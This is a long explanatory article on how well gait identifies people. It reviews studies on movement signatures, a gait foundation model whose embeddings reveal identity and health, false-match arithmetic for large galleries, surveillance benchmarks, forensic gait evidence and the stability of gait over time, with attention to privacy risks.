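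Shuffling the frames of each silhouette clip lowered one video network's accuracy from 95% to 44% and another's from 96% to 81%. Lei and colleagues see this as evidence that the order of movement matters. It probably does, but the size of the drop may depend more on the network than on how much identifying information the order carries, since the image network did well without any information about order.

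Kviatkovsky, Rivlin and Shimshoni (2026), in *Person Identification from Contextual Motion*, came closer to isolating movement. They built a game in which the player uses any limb to intercept asteroids flying across a screen, while a depth camera tracks the player's skeleton. In this experiment, they scaled every body part to a standard length before comparing players. They warn that body size is deceptively useful in small samples, because height alone may distinguish a few dozen people quite well but would work much less well with ten times as many.

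After each interception, the software updated the probability that the player was each of 22 known people, then chose the asteroid likely to reveal most about who was playing. It needed an average of 4.5 interceptions to give the right person a probability of 80%, and seven to reach 90%. When the researchers added 148 simulated people, made by blending the movements of real ones, reaching 80% took 13 interceptions. The movements clearly still carried some identifying information after the researchers had equalised limb lengths, but one short movement was usually not enough to identify the player.

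Players may be identifiable partly by which limb they use, since left-handed and right-handed players tend to reach differently. The recordings were spread over three months, but Kviatkovsky and colleagues do not say whether each player's training and test recordings came from separate days.

Another comparison used recordings of 40 people performing everyday actions. An older method based on body measurements identified 28.6% of them correctly, while a neural network that received the whole moving skeleton identified 67.5%. The skeleton data also included limb lengths, so the difference does not measure the effect of movement alone. On a smaller dataset of 29 people, the best method ignored the order of poses and identified people correctly 99% of the time. Kviatkovsky and colleagues doubt that this method would work as well with many more people, because body measurements would distinguish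 them less clearly.

### How to test movement alone

*Decoding identity from motion*, a study of how people recognise themselves and others, sets two requirements for a personal motion signature. It should be largely stable over time and differ from other people's. The second requirement is hard to meet because human body mechanics make everyone move in broadly similar ways. Testing both requires recording the same people on several days, with fresh clothes and newly attached markers each time.

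The bodies must also look the same. Ordinary video cannot achieve this, and *Idiosyncratic body motion influences person recognition* (2016) notes that experiments with realistic footage often leave strong cues to identity in body shape and clothing. Researchers could instead transfer each walk to one standard digital figure, with the same limbs and outline for everyone. A single frame would still show posture, so comparing the results for single frames with those for whole walks would show how much movement adds.

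A second test would set movement against build. If researchers gave Ben's digital body Anna's walk, software that recognises movement should identify the figure as Anna, while software that recognises build should identify it as Ben. *Retrieving Information from Human Movement Patterns* describes a similar psychology experiment on how viewers judge a walker's sex. The sideways sway of the upper body pointed to one sex and the proportions of the shoulders and hips to the other, and viewers' judgements followed the sway.

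None of the experiments above combines these controls for walking. Even if one did, equalising the bodies in a recording would not completely separate movement from build, because build affects how people move. Hanisch and colleagues note that the rhythm of a walk depends partly on leg length. Anna's rhythm and joint angles alone could therefore still reveal something about her height, which software might use to pick her out.

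## One embedding that reveals both identity and health

Software can estimate height and other personal details from a person's walk. Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, trained an encoder for medical research, compared its embeddings with thousands of health measurements, and tested how well the embeddings distinguish people. The embeddings contained information about both health and identity, although the encoder's training used no labels for either.

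The first version of the study, from March 2026, covers 3,414 adults. The November version, published in *Nature Medicine*, covers 3,328 and reports slightly fewer health associations (Öz, 2026, *The Way You Walk Could Reveal Clues to Your Liver And Sleep*).

### The recordings and the encoder

The participants belong to the Human Phenotype Project, an Israeli study that plans to examine its volunteers every two years for 25 years. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they performed up to five motor tasks in front of a single depth camera. The tasks were walking on a treadmill at 3 km/h for three minutes, walking on a treadmill at their own pace for one minute, walking on the spot for one minute, repeatedly standing up from a chair for 30 seconds, and standing still with their eyes closed for 30 seconds.

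The camera's software estimated the positions of 32 joints 30 times a second. Gabet and colleagues dropped six hand joints that the software located poorly, leaving 26. They then trained a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a movement. During training, they hid about 70% of each recording, mostly by removing four of six body regions for about half a second at a time. The reconstructed joints were on average about 8 mm from their recorded positions.

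The encoder computes 128 features for each joint in each frame. To summarise a recording, the software groups the joints into head, torso, arms and legs. For each group it keeps every feature's average and a value near its peak (the 99th percentile), which gives 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers. Gabet and colleagues chose this layout from five candidates because it predicted age best. It merges the left and right limbs, so it probably loses some of the asymmetry that helps identify a walker. A layout chosen for recognition might distinguish people better.

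### How well the embeddings separate people

To test for identity, Gabet and colleagues compared the embeddings of the first and last "stride" of each session. "Stride" here probably means the 30-second segment that the encoder takes as input, since machine-learning researchers also use the word for the step from one segment to the next. Among 100 people who came back for another visit, the mean cosine similarity was 0.86 within a session and 0.42 between the end of one visit and the start of the next. Pairs of different people averaged close to zero.

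A larger comparison, covering 3,305 visits, found a Cohen's *d* of 3.49 between same-person pairs from one session and pairs of different people. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around their mean. Psychologists often call a *d* of 0.8 large, but finding one person among thousands requires much more separation than showing that two groups differ.

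Gabet and colleagues do not report error rates, but *d* gives an estimate if both sets of scores follow normal, bell-shaped curves of equal width. In units of one standard deviation, the scores for different people then centre on 0 and those for the same person on 3.49. For a threshold *t*,

false match rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of true matches found = Φ(3.49 − *t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The two kinds of error are equally frequent halfway between the means, at 1.745, where the equal error rate is about 4%.

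| Threshold | False match rate | True matches found | Expected false matches among 3,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.745 | 4% | 96% | about 120 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 88% | 30 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 66% | 3 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 41% | 0.3 |

An equal error rate of 4% might be acceptable for checking one person's claimed identity, but in a search through 3,000 strangers it would produce about 120 false matches. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the software would miss about a third of the true matches and still return about three strangers. A shortlist that small could be useful to someone with other information about the person they are looking for.

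The curves cannot have equal widths, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. If the means are 0 and 0.86, a *d* of 3.49 implies a standard deviation of about 0.25, and a normal curve of that width centred on 0.86 would put more than a quarter of its scores above 1. The same-person scores are therefore probably more tightly bunched than the different-person scores. If their standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.33 respectively, *d* would be about the same and the equal error rate would fall to about 2%. But the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1% would be just above 1, so the software would find no true matches. The estimated equal error rate of 4% is therefore fairly robust, but the true match rate of 66% is only a rough guide.

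The test conditions were also favourable. Both recordings in each same-person pair came from one session, so any errors the software made in locating that person's joints probably appeared in both. The different-person pairs included many easy cases, such as a young man and an older woman. Most participants had also contributed to the encoder's training data, though this may matter less because the network reconstructed recordings held back from training almost as accurately as those it was trained on.

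### What body proportions may contribute

The software centred every skeleton on the pelvis and divided all positions by the distance from there to the farthest joint, usually one in the foot. Gabet and colleagues say this makes the data independent of body size, but differences in proportions remain, as they do in Cosma and Radoi's skeletons.

Training probably encodes such proportions in the embedding, since placing a hidden ankle to within 8 mm requires a good estimate of lower-leg length. Adult limb lengths barely change between visits, so they could explain part of the 0.42 similarity. Researchers could measure how much by giving every skeleton the same limb lengths, retraining the encoder and repeating the comparison. Gabet and colleagues do not report such a test.

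Research on brain scans suggests that a few body measurements can be enough to re-identify someone. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested several encoders not trained to recognise patients. One of them, AnatCL, had a re-identification rate above 90% on two datasets. Matching patients by only the three anatomical measurements used to guide AnatCL's training worked almost as well as using its full embeddings.

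### Why an average across visits gives no match rate

A mean similarity of 0.42 between visits is well above the average for different people. But how many of the 100 returning participants the software could have recognised depends on the spread of individual scores, which the mean does not show.

Two invented groups of 100 people illustrate this. In the first group, everyone has a similarity of 0.42 between visits. In the second, 50 people have a similarity of 0.80 and the other 50 have 0.04, so the average is also 0.42. If scores for different people follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, a threshold of 0.77 gives a false match rate of 0.1%. At that threshold, the software recognises nobody in the first group and half of the second. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.30, the software recognises everyone in the first group and still half of the second, but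 it also accepts about 12% of strangers.

Gabet and colleagues do not state how much time passed between the visits. The project's schedule suggests about two years, and the gap was at most three, the length of the recording period. Besides ageing, the participants' shoes, clothes and health may have changed, as may the camera's exact position. Even with the full set of scores, a match rate near 50% measured on 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

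### What the embeddings reveal about the body

Gabet and colleagues examined what else the embeddings contained by training simple prediction models on some participants and testing them on others. The models distinguished men from women with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.997, meaning that a randomly chosen man would get a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman 99.7% of the time.

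For measurements such as age, the study reports the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For age, *r* was 0.69 in men and 0.68 in women. It was only 0.46 and 0.51 when age was predicted from height and conventional gait measurements, such as stride length and steps per minute. Todt and colleagues predicted age much less accurately, probably because their participants were all young adults, while those in the Israeli study were 20 to 79.

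For body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), the correlation was 0.88 in men and 0.90 in women. This is surprising because a skeleton of 26 joints doesn't include the body's outline. But the camera's software estimates the joints from the visible surface of the body, so a wide waist may shift the estimated positions of the hips and spine. A skeleton from a depth camera may therefore contain information about body shape as well as joint positions.

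The March version found statistically significant associations with 1,980 of 3,210 characteristics, and the November version with 1,887. These characteristics include bone density, grip strength, cholesterol, breathing during sleep and liver stiffness. Öz reports that predictions of liver stiffness were as informative as liver blood tests. The total overstates how many separate facts a recording reveals, since the list includes 182 measurements of bone and 108 of fat and lean tissue, many of them closely related.

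Some of these associations arise because older or heavier people move differently and also have different blood test results. Gabet and colleagues therefore tested whether adding the embedding improved predictions that already used age, BMI, height and fat around the internal organs. It improved predictions of 697 characteristics in men and 611 in women. When the embedding was the only input, the numbers were 1,098 and 1,205.

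The embedding also improved predictions of some self-reported diagnoses and medicines. In men, the largest gains were for depression, glaucoma, insomnia, back pain and peptic ulcers. In women, they included irritable bowel syndrome, psoriasis, headache and diabetes. Antidepressant use was partly predictable in both sexes. Gabet and colleagues note that these drugs can affect movement, so a person's gait may reflect the treatment as well as the illness.

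The statistical test for these gains was lenient. Gabet and colleagues divided the same participants into training and test groups in 15 different ways, then treated the 15 results as separate observations, so even a very small improvement can pass the test if it recurs each time. Passing shows that a gain does not depend on one lucky division, but it is much weaker evidence that the gain would appear in new people.

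The participants were mostly healthy Ashkenazi Jewish adults, and all the recordings came from one type of camera. Three of the researchers work for the company that makes the recording system. Adam Gabet told Öz that the model still needs independent testing.

### From an association to one person

An association across thousands of people may reveal very little about any one of them. With 3,414 participants, a correlation of about 0.04 can be statistically significant. If a prediction has correlation *r* with the true value, its typical error is

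spread of the characteristic × √(1 − *r*²)

where the spread is the standard deviation in the group. With a correlation of 0.04, the error is less than 0.1% smaller than if the model had simply guessed the average for everyone. Even a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only about 5%.

Ages in the study had a standard deviation of about ten years. A correlation of 0.69 reduces the typical error to about seven years, so the software could usually tell a 30-year-old from a 65-year-old but not from a 36-year-old. It predicts BMI much more precisely, with a typical error equivalent to about 5 kg for a woman 1.65 metres tall. An embedding therefore comes close to disclosing a person's sex and approximate build, but it indicates age only broadly.

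Diagnoses are harder to infer because most people do not have any given illness. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have depression, and a model predicts it from gait with an AUC of 0.70, with the scores of people with and without depression following normal curves of equal width. If the employer sets the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the employees without depression, the model flags 95 of them and about 15 of the 50 who have it. A flagged employee then has about a 14% chance of having depression, compared with 5% for an employee chosen at random.

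No doctor could diagnose anyone on that basis. Gabet told Öz that medical use would first require clinical studies showing good specificity (few false alarms among people without the condition). An insurer might still profit from such weak predictions, because small differences in risk add up across many customers. Most customers charged more as a result would not have the illness.

### Why sharing the embedding is risky

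An embedding can help someone recognise a walker and estimate aspects of their health, even though it may look safer to share than the original recording. In this study, the encoder reduces the 70,200 joint coordinates in a 30-second segment to 1,024 numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

Suppose a gym admits members by comparing their gait with a stored list of names and embeddings. The gym needs the list only to check identity. But anyone who obtains it and has a prediction model trained on embeddings from the same encoder can estimate each member's body fat or chance of having diabetes, even if the gym never asked about their health.

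When a hospital shares embeddings with patients' diagnoses but without their names, the main risk is re-identification. Anyone who correctly matches a named recording to an embedding learns the diagnosis without having to infer it. They may also learn much more about the person. For example, *Deep phenotyping of health-disease continuum in the Human Phenotype Project* (2025) describes files that cover participants' medical history, lifestyle, blood tests, sleep and medical imaging.

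The project does not publish these data, but researchers at universities and other research institutions can apply for access and typically receive it within a few days. The application process limits who receives the embeddings but does not make them less revealing.

Deleting the part that identifies people while keeping the health information would be difficult. When Gabet and colleagues hid different parts of the body in the treadmill recordings, the legs mattered most for predictions in 9 of 12 body systems. In the motion-capture experiment by Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues, the legs alone were enough to identify all 57 participants. Some of the same features probably reveal both health and identity. For example, an unusually slow or uneven step can be a symptom of illness and also make a person easier to identify.

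*Discovering individual-specific gait signatures from data-driven models of neuromechanical dynamics*, an earlier study of healthy people and people with neurological impairments, was designed to compare both individuals and the severity of their impairments using one compact description of each person's gait.

Whoever releases an embedding also cannot know everything it will reveal, because others can later train new models to make predictions from it. The range of health predictions from movement is already growing. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026), for example, presents an encoder that turns a day of wrist accelerometer readings into a general description of a person's health. If a researcher needs only an estimate of liver stiffness, the hospital could run the model itself and share that one number, which would reveal far less than the full embedding.

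## How distinctive gait is in larger populations

A characteristic can distinguish a few hundred people fairly well without being unique to any of them. For example, only about one in 365 pairs of strangers share a birthday, so a birthday usually identifies one person in an office of ten, but in a town of 10,000 about 27 people share each date. One study that tried to measure the uniqueness of gait found an error rate of almost exactly one in 365.

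### A test with 488 people

For *Uniqueness of gait kinematics in a cohort study* (2021), Park, Lee and Koo recruited 500 healthy people in Seongnam, South Korea, and obtained usable recordings of 488. Ten cameras tracked reflective markers on each person as they walked barefoot along a 10-metre track at a comfortable speed. Two walks gave four gait cycles per person.

To focus on movement, the researchers recorded the direction of each of 16 body segments but not its length. With three numbers per direction and 101 moments per cycle, each cycle became a list of 4,848 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones, to shorten each list to 30 numbers that captured 90% of the variation.

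A classifier used the difference between two gait cycles to predict whether both came from the same person. It was right for 99.71% of pairs, with an equal error rate of 0.27%. Park and colleagues compare this error rate with 0.022% in fingerprint verification competitions, 3% for finger electrical impedance, and 8% for lip movements during speech. They conclude that gait is about as unique as facial movement or finger impedance, but less unique than fingerprints. The fingerprint error rate is about 12 times lower than the gait rate, although it comes from different people and a different kind of test.

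The way the researchers split their data may have inflated the gait result. Four cycles per person give six same-person pairs, or 2,928 in all, and the researchers added 2,928 of the 1.9 million possible pairs of different people. They trained the classifier on four fifths of these pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been tested. They don't describe keeping each person's pairs on the same side of the split. If the software assigned pairs at random, almost every same-person pair in a test had another pair from that person in the training data. The chance of having none is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. The principal component analysis also used everyone's walks, including those in the test.

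This overlap probably matters less here than it would for a classifier that identifies individuals. The software received only the difference between two cycles, so it could not simply memorise each participant's walk. It could still learn how much particular participants vary from one step to the next. Training on some people and testing on others would avoid the overlap, and might produce a higher error rate.

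The recordings were also unusually favourable for identification. Each person attended only one session, and their four gait cycles were probably recorded within minutes of each other, with the markers in the same places. Park and colleagues expect more errors with footage from a single surveillance camera, and they call for research on how weight, injury and ageing affect the result.

The 0.27% error rate is based on only about eight mistakes in 2,928 pairs of different people. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.12% and 0.54%.

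### From one comparison to a whole gallery

In the earlier example of the courier and the ten colleagues, the chance of a false match grew with the size of the gallery. If the false match rate is *p* and the comparisons are independent, a stranger avoids matching any of *N* people with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

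and the average number of false matches is *Np*. With *p* = 0.0027 and *N* = 300, (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is 0.44, so the chance of at least one false match is about 56%. The table compares gait with fingerprints, using the two equal error rates that Park and colleagues give.

| People in the gallery | Gait: average false matches | Gait: chance of at least one | Fingerprints: average false matches | Fingerprints: chance of at least one |
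|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 24% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.81 | 56% | 0.07 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 93% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 27 | nearly 100% | 2.2 | 89% |

At the 4% error rate estimated earlier for the embeddings of Gabet and colleagues, a gallery of 10,000 would produce 400 false matches.

Uniqueness is a stronger claim than this, because it requires that no two people in the group match. The 488 participants form 118,828 pairs, and at a false match rate of 0.27%, about 320 of them would match falsely. Even among 23 people, who form 253 pairs, there is about an even chance that two match, which is about the same as the chance that two share a birthday. Park and colleagues put the chance that ten people all have distinguishable gaits at about 76%, but they count each pair twice and compare each person with themselves. Ten people form only 45 pairs,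 which gives 89%.

Real comparisons are not fully independent. If some people walk in a very common way, false matches will cluster on them. The average number of false matches stays the same, but many strangers will match nobody and a few will match many people.

A higher threshold would reduce false matches, but the Korean study cannot show how many true matches that threshold would miss in a large gallery. With 2,928 pairs of different people, the lowest nonzero false-match rate the study could observe is 1 in 2,928. Even that rate would produce three or four false matches in a gallery of 10,000.

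Gallery size affects some measures of accuracy and not others. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2019) simulated galleries of up to 100,000 people and repeated the analysis with photographs of about 13,000 real faces. The equal error rate stayed stable as the gallery grew, because it describes single comparisons. Rank-1 accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the gallery doubled. In one simulation, it fell from about 58% with 1,000 people to below 15% with 64,000, or roughly seven points per doubling.

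*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a study of face recognition, cites research that explains why accuracy falls as a gallery grows. The right person's score hardly changes, but the gallery becomes more likely to contain a strong lookalike. This should hold for gait too, although accuracy may fall faster or more slowly than it does for faces.

Friedman and colleagues also found that more information about each person can offset the effect of a larger gallery, provided the new measurements don't just repeat the old ones. Gait data seem to contain a limited amount of such information. When Park and colleagues increased the number of components from 6 to 30, the equal error rate fell from 2.77% to 0.27%. It was no lower with 50 components (0.27%) or 120 (0.34%), though a better method might extract more from the same walks.

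### What a match means when the person may not be in the gallery

Suppose the police store gait data for 300 wanted people, and 1,000 people pass a camera, ten of whom are on the list. With an equal error rate of 0.27%, the software would recognise nearly all ten. It would also match about 550 of the other 990 with at least one wanted person. Less than 2% of the people it flagged would be on the list.

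The same software could score close to 100% in a closed-set test, where the 990 strangers never appear.

To reduce the false alarms from 550 to ten, the operator would need a false match rate of about 1 in 30,000 per comparison, one-eightieth of 0.27%. Half the people flagged would still be strangers, even if the stricter threshold missed none of the wanted people.

*RealGait* (2022) uses a measure designed for searches that may include people who are not in the database. The researchers fix the share of these strangers that the software may wrongly accept, then count how often it both accepts a known person and ranks the right name first. If the software may accept every stranger, the result equals ordinary rank-1 accuracy.

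### Recognition in public places

Most recent gait research uses video rather than laboratory markers, and its main benchmarks contain far more people. Gait3D, the supermarket dataset on which FoundationGait reached 48.0%, contains 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes GREW, a dataset of 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras in large public areas. The standard GREW test uses 6,000 people who do not appear in the training data, with two recordings of each person in the gallery and two used as probes.

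CCPG is smaller, with 200 people, but tests recognition after a change of clothes. CCGR-MINI is harder because several conditions can change at once. The table gives the highest rank-1 score on each of these four benchmarks from three recent papers: *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *GAITSNIPPET* (Hou and colleagues). The CCPG figure leaves out *GAITSNIPPET* because its results on that benchmark are not comparable with the others.

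| Benchmark | What the test involves | Highest rank-1 accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait3D | Surveillance cameras in a supermarket | 85.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| GREW | Hundreds of cameras in public areas | 85.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| CCPG | Full change of clothes | 88.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| CCGR-MINI | Several changes at once | 42.4% | Hou and colleagues |

Accuracy on Gait3D has improved quickly. GaitSet, a well-known method from 2019, correctly identifies only 36.7% of probes. The system that now reaches 85.6% combines silhouettes, joint positions and a map of body parts. It places the right person among its top five candidates 94.2% of the time, which would be useful to an investigator who can check five people by other means.

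These scores come from closed-set tests, and the GREW figure has a further limitation. Guo and colleagues collected all the GREW footage on one day in July 2020, so most people probably wore the same clothes in the gallery and the probe. The test is therefore closer to tracking someone across a city for an afternoon than to recognising them a month later.

The dataset also includes 233,857 recordings of people seen by only one camera, which researchers can add to the gallery as distractors. Guo and colleagues report that they make recognition harder, as expected with a larger gallery, but the standard test does not include them.

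Accuracy also falls when the footage comes from a place the software wasn't trained on. Lin and colleagues' own system identified 81.6% of probes on Gait3D after training on other people from the same dataset, but only 28.8% after training on CCPG and 26.3% after training on SUSTech1K. The tests with different training datasets are closer to the situation of a police force that installs cameras at a new site and has no labelled recordings from it.

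A system trained on Gait3D and tested on CCPG identified 83.8% of probes when people carried a bag, but only 15.0% after a full change of clothes. Much of what it had learned from Gait3D's supermarket footage was apparently the outline of clothing. A high score on Gait3D may therefore overstate how distinctive people's walks are.

Duan and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by describing each frame through 184 settings of a digital body, which record how the trunk, limbs and hands bend but leave out the body's outline. Using these settings alone, they identified 64.9% of probes on CCPG after a full change of clothes, and adding silhouettes raised the figure to 87.1%. On CCGR-MINI, a harder test, they identified only 10.9% with the settings alone and 41.6% with silhouettes added.

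Small differences between papers' results mean little. Duan and colleagues report 78.6% and Hou and colleagues report 90.5% for the same older method, DeepGaitV2, on the same change of clothes in CCPG, probably because they prepared or paired the recordings differently.

### Recognition at up to 100 metres

Supporters of gait recognition often say it is useful at a distance. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 people, who walked outdoors up to 100 metres from the cameras in two sessions several weeks apart. One camera was at ground level and others pointed down from the third floor of a building. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, helped fund the project.

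The gallery held one normal walk per person from the first session, and all the probes came from the second. The researchers used four existing systems without training them on the new footage. They compared only walks in different directions, so a front view, for example, was never matched against another front view.

The best average rank-1 accuracy for normal walking was 28.7% from the ground and 26.8% from the third floor. Random guessing would give 1.4%. When people wore a different jacket, the best averages were about 24% from both positions. *BiggerGait*, which had averaged 89.5% on a dataset with many changes of clothing, identified 3.2% of normal walks from the ground and 8.8% from the third floor.

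Distance is only one possible reason for these low scores. The systems were also tested on unfamiliar footage, with a gap of several weeks and a change of viewpoint, and the researchers deliberately moved the ground-level camera between sessions. The experiment does not separate the effects of these factors, but it shows that a system that scores 85% on a public benchmark can score below 30% among only 70 people, in conditions that a border agency might plausibly face.

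Komaty and colleagues also tested face recognition. At 100 metres without a zoom lens, a face covered about 18 by 22 pixels, and from the third floor the best system had an equal error rate of 36.7%. With a zoom lens, all four systems missed at most 2.5% of true matches, although the participants had stopped and turned towards the camera. A sharp picture of a face is therefore much stronger evidence than gait.

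### Gait in police work and in court

In criminal cases, a human examiner usually compares footage of an offender with footage of a suspect. This is verification, because the police already have a suspect. *Forensic podiatry in the identification of gait by CCTV* (Castro-Méndez, Tovaruela-Carrión and colleagues, 2025) traces the first use of forensic gait analysis as admissible scientific evidence to *R v Saunders*, a London trial in 2000 where the podiatrist Haydn Kelly testified. Courts in several other countries have since admitted it alongside other evidence.

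Castro-Méndez and colleagues reviewed nine studies of two approaches. In observational analysis, an examiner notes features in the footage, such as a turned-out foot or an uneven arm swing. In angular analysis, the examiner measures joint angles. The reviewers prefer observational analysis by trained experts, which they describe as highly accurate and repeatable. They find the evidence for joint angles inconclusive, partly because clothes, shoes and mood can alter the measurements.

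The examiners' case for gait analysis is strongest when there is little other evidence. Robbers often cover their faces and wear gloves, but a camera can still record their gait, which they are less likely to disguise if they don't know they are being recorded. Experience also seems to help, as 11 podiatrists in a 2020 study identified walkers more accurately than 19 people without such experience. An examiner can sometimes rule a suspect out, which may be easier than showing that two recordings match.

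The accuracy figures are weaker than the reviewers' conclusion suggests. In a 2013 study, seven experienced analysts watched five sets of footage, each showing a target walker and five suspects in identical clothing. In 71% of cases, they correctly judged whether a suspect's gait was compatible with the target's. The review does not divide the 29% of errors into false matches and missed matches, a distinction a court would need. If one suspect in each set was the target, an analyst who rejected every suspect would have been right 80% of the time.

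If the errors were evenly balanced, analysts would recognise 71% of true matches and wrongly match 29% of innocent suspects. If other evidence gave a suspect a one-in-five chance of being the offender, a match from such an analyst would raise that chance to 38%, which gives the prosecution some support but is far from an identification.

Two other studies tested the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, a checklist for describing how someone walks. Fourteen analysts used it to describe computer-generated walkers whose features the researchers had programmed. About 75% of their descriptions were correct. Analysts gave the same answer on repeated viewings about 80% of the time and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These figures measure how well people describe a walk, not how often they identify the right person.

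Critics can also point to the small research base. The four studies that measured joint angles or other gait parameters each included between 8 and 21 walkers. In the smallest, people walked barefoot, in sports shoes, in combat boots, in a full-face helmet and when tired, and their gait changed enough to complicate identification. Castro-Méndez and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of researchers produced much of the work. Castro-Méndez and colleagues call gait unique to each individual, but accept that no expert can tell a court that nobody else walks similarly.

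The value of a matching feature depends on how rare it is, and groups of 8 to 21 people are too small to show that. Suppose the offender in some footage walks with the left ankle turned inwards, as one adult in 100 does, and an examiner always notices this feature. If other evidence has narrowed the case to five equally likely suspects, and the examiner finds the feature in one of them without checking the others, there is about a 96% probability that this person is the offender. If the police have only the footage, and the offender could be any of a city's 100,000 adults, about 1,000 people share the feature and each has a 0.1% probability of being the offender. Gait can therefore be useful supporting evidence even when it would be nearly worthless alone. But both calculations need a reliable figure for how common the feature is, and an examiner who relies on experience is estimating that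 figure.

Comparing gaits can involve a lot of judgement, as it did after a Danish bank robbery in 2004. Aung and Kusakunniran (2024) report in *A comprehensive review of gait analysis using deep learning approaches* that the police noticed the robber's unusual walk and consulted experts at the University of Copenhagen. The experts asked for footage of the suspect from the same angle. They found similarities, including an inward-turned left ankle, and differences, such as a wider stance and a slight forward lean. The court convicted the suspect and called gait analysis a valuable tool. Someone had to decide that the similarities identified the man and that the differences were due only to the occasion. That decision is hard to check without data on how much one person's walk varies and how often two people share such features.

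Police can also use software to search footage before they have a suspect. In October 2026, police in Nagpur, India, arrested a man suspected of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reports that they identified him by analysing walking styles in footage from more than 80 cameras, with the help of AI tools and unspecified "technical data". Police said he often changed his clothes to avoid recognition. Gait would be most valuable in such cases, but current software is often least reliable when people change their clothes.

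The report does not name the software, give its error rate, or explain how much the gait comparison contributed. An arrest does not establish that the match was correct. To estimate how often such searches go wrong, the police would have to record everyone the software flagged, including people officers later ruled out, and test the software on footage of people walking whose identities they already knew.

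## How stable gait is over days, months and years

Searching stored footage by gait can identify people only if they still walk much as they did when they were recorded. The longer gait stays stable, the more useful the footage is to police, and the longer everyone else in it remains at risk of being identified.

### Why stability creates risk

Suppose a hospital records Anna's walk in 2026 and shares the recording with a code in place of her name. To find her in the data, someone would need a named recording of her made while her gait signature still matched. If that signature lasts ten years rather than a week, a named recording from 2035 would be enough, and Anna can't know who will be recording people then.

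She also can't know what software they will have. On the supermarket benchmark Gait3D, the best recent program identifies more than twice as many probes as one from 2019, and anyone who has recordings from 2019 can run it on them. The risk from a shared recording can therefore grow for some years, even as the person's walk slowly changes.

Stability also lets someone link records from different years. A recording from 2026 might come with a diagnosis, one from 2029 with an employment record and one from 2032 with a home address. Even if the person's gait in 2032 no longer matches their gait in 2026, the 2029 recording may match both and so connect them. Errors accumulate with each link, so if each is right 90% of the time, a chain of four is right about 66% of the time. But a watch that records every day leaves very short gaps, so gradual change in gait offers little protection against whoever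 holds its data.

People can't replace their gait as they would a leaked password. They could disguise it for a while, but they would have to keep doing so wherever there might be a sensor. If someone steals a gym's list of members' gait embeddings, the gym could switch to a different encoder so that the stolen embeddings no longer open its doors. However, a thief who also has the old encoder could still identify members by running new recordings through it and comparing the results with the stolen list.

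### Measuring how well a feature persists

Researchers have to record the same people more than once to find out how long a feature of someone's walk lasts. Vidal and Lacquaniti distinguish a person's movement style, which is fairly stable, from variation that may soon disappear. They point out that in most studies of variation in movement, researchers don't check which of the two they have measured.

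Friedman, Rigas and colleagues (2016), in *Method to Assess the Temporal Persistence of Potential Biometric Features*, recommend a statistic called the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in a feature that lies between people:

ICC = *V*<sub>people</sub> / (*V*<sub>people</sub> + *V*<sub>occasion</sub> + *V*<sub>residual</sub>)

Each *V* is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. *V*<sub>people</sub> measures how much people differ from one another. *V*<sub>occasion</sub> measures changes that affect everyone alike, such as everyone walking faster because the second recording was on a cold day. *V*<sub>residual</sub> covers everything else, including changes in individual people and measurement error. The ICC is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same value, and close to 0 if a person's value on one day doesn't help predict their value on the next.

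In an invented example, people's steps per minute differ with a standard deviation of 8, so *V*<sub>people</sub> is 64. If the variance from the occasion is 4 and the remaining variance is 12, the ICC is 64/80, or 0.8. In a group of young men of similar height, the standard deviation between people might be only 4. *V*<sub>people</sub> would then be 16 and the ICC 16/32, or 0.5, even though each person's walk is just as steady. An ICC therefore describes a feature in a particular group, and the same feature may identify someone easily in a mixed crowd but not in a football team.

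Friedman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb under which an ICC of at least 0.75 is excellent and one below 0.40 is poor. They calculated the ICC of every feature in ten datasets, eight of eye movements during reading and two of gait. They then compared recognition accuracy using the most persistent features, the less persistent ones, and all of them together. The most persistent features gave the highest rank-1 accuracy in nine of the ten datasets, counting one tie. The full set always contained these features plus at least as many others, so adding less persistent features usually made recognition worse.

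The two gait datasets had high median intraclass correlations, 0.72 for 112 people and 0.87 for 107, and the best rank-1 accuracy was about 80% in both. But each person's two recordings generally came from the same day, so these figures provide little evidence about whether gait stays stable over months.

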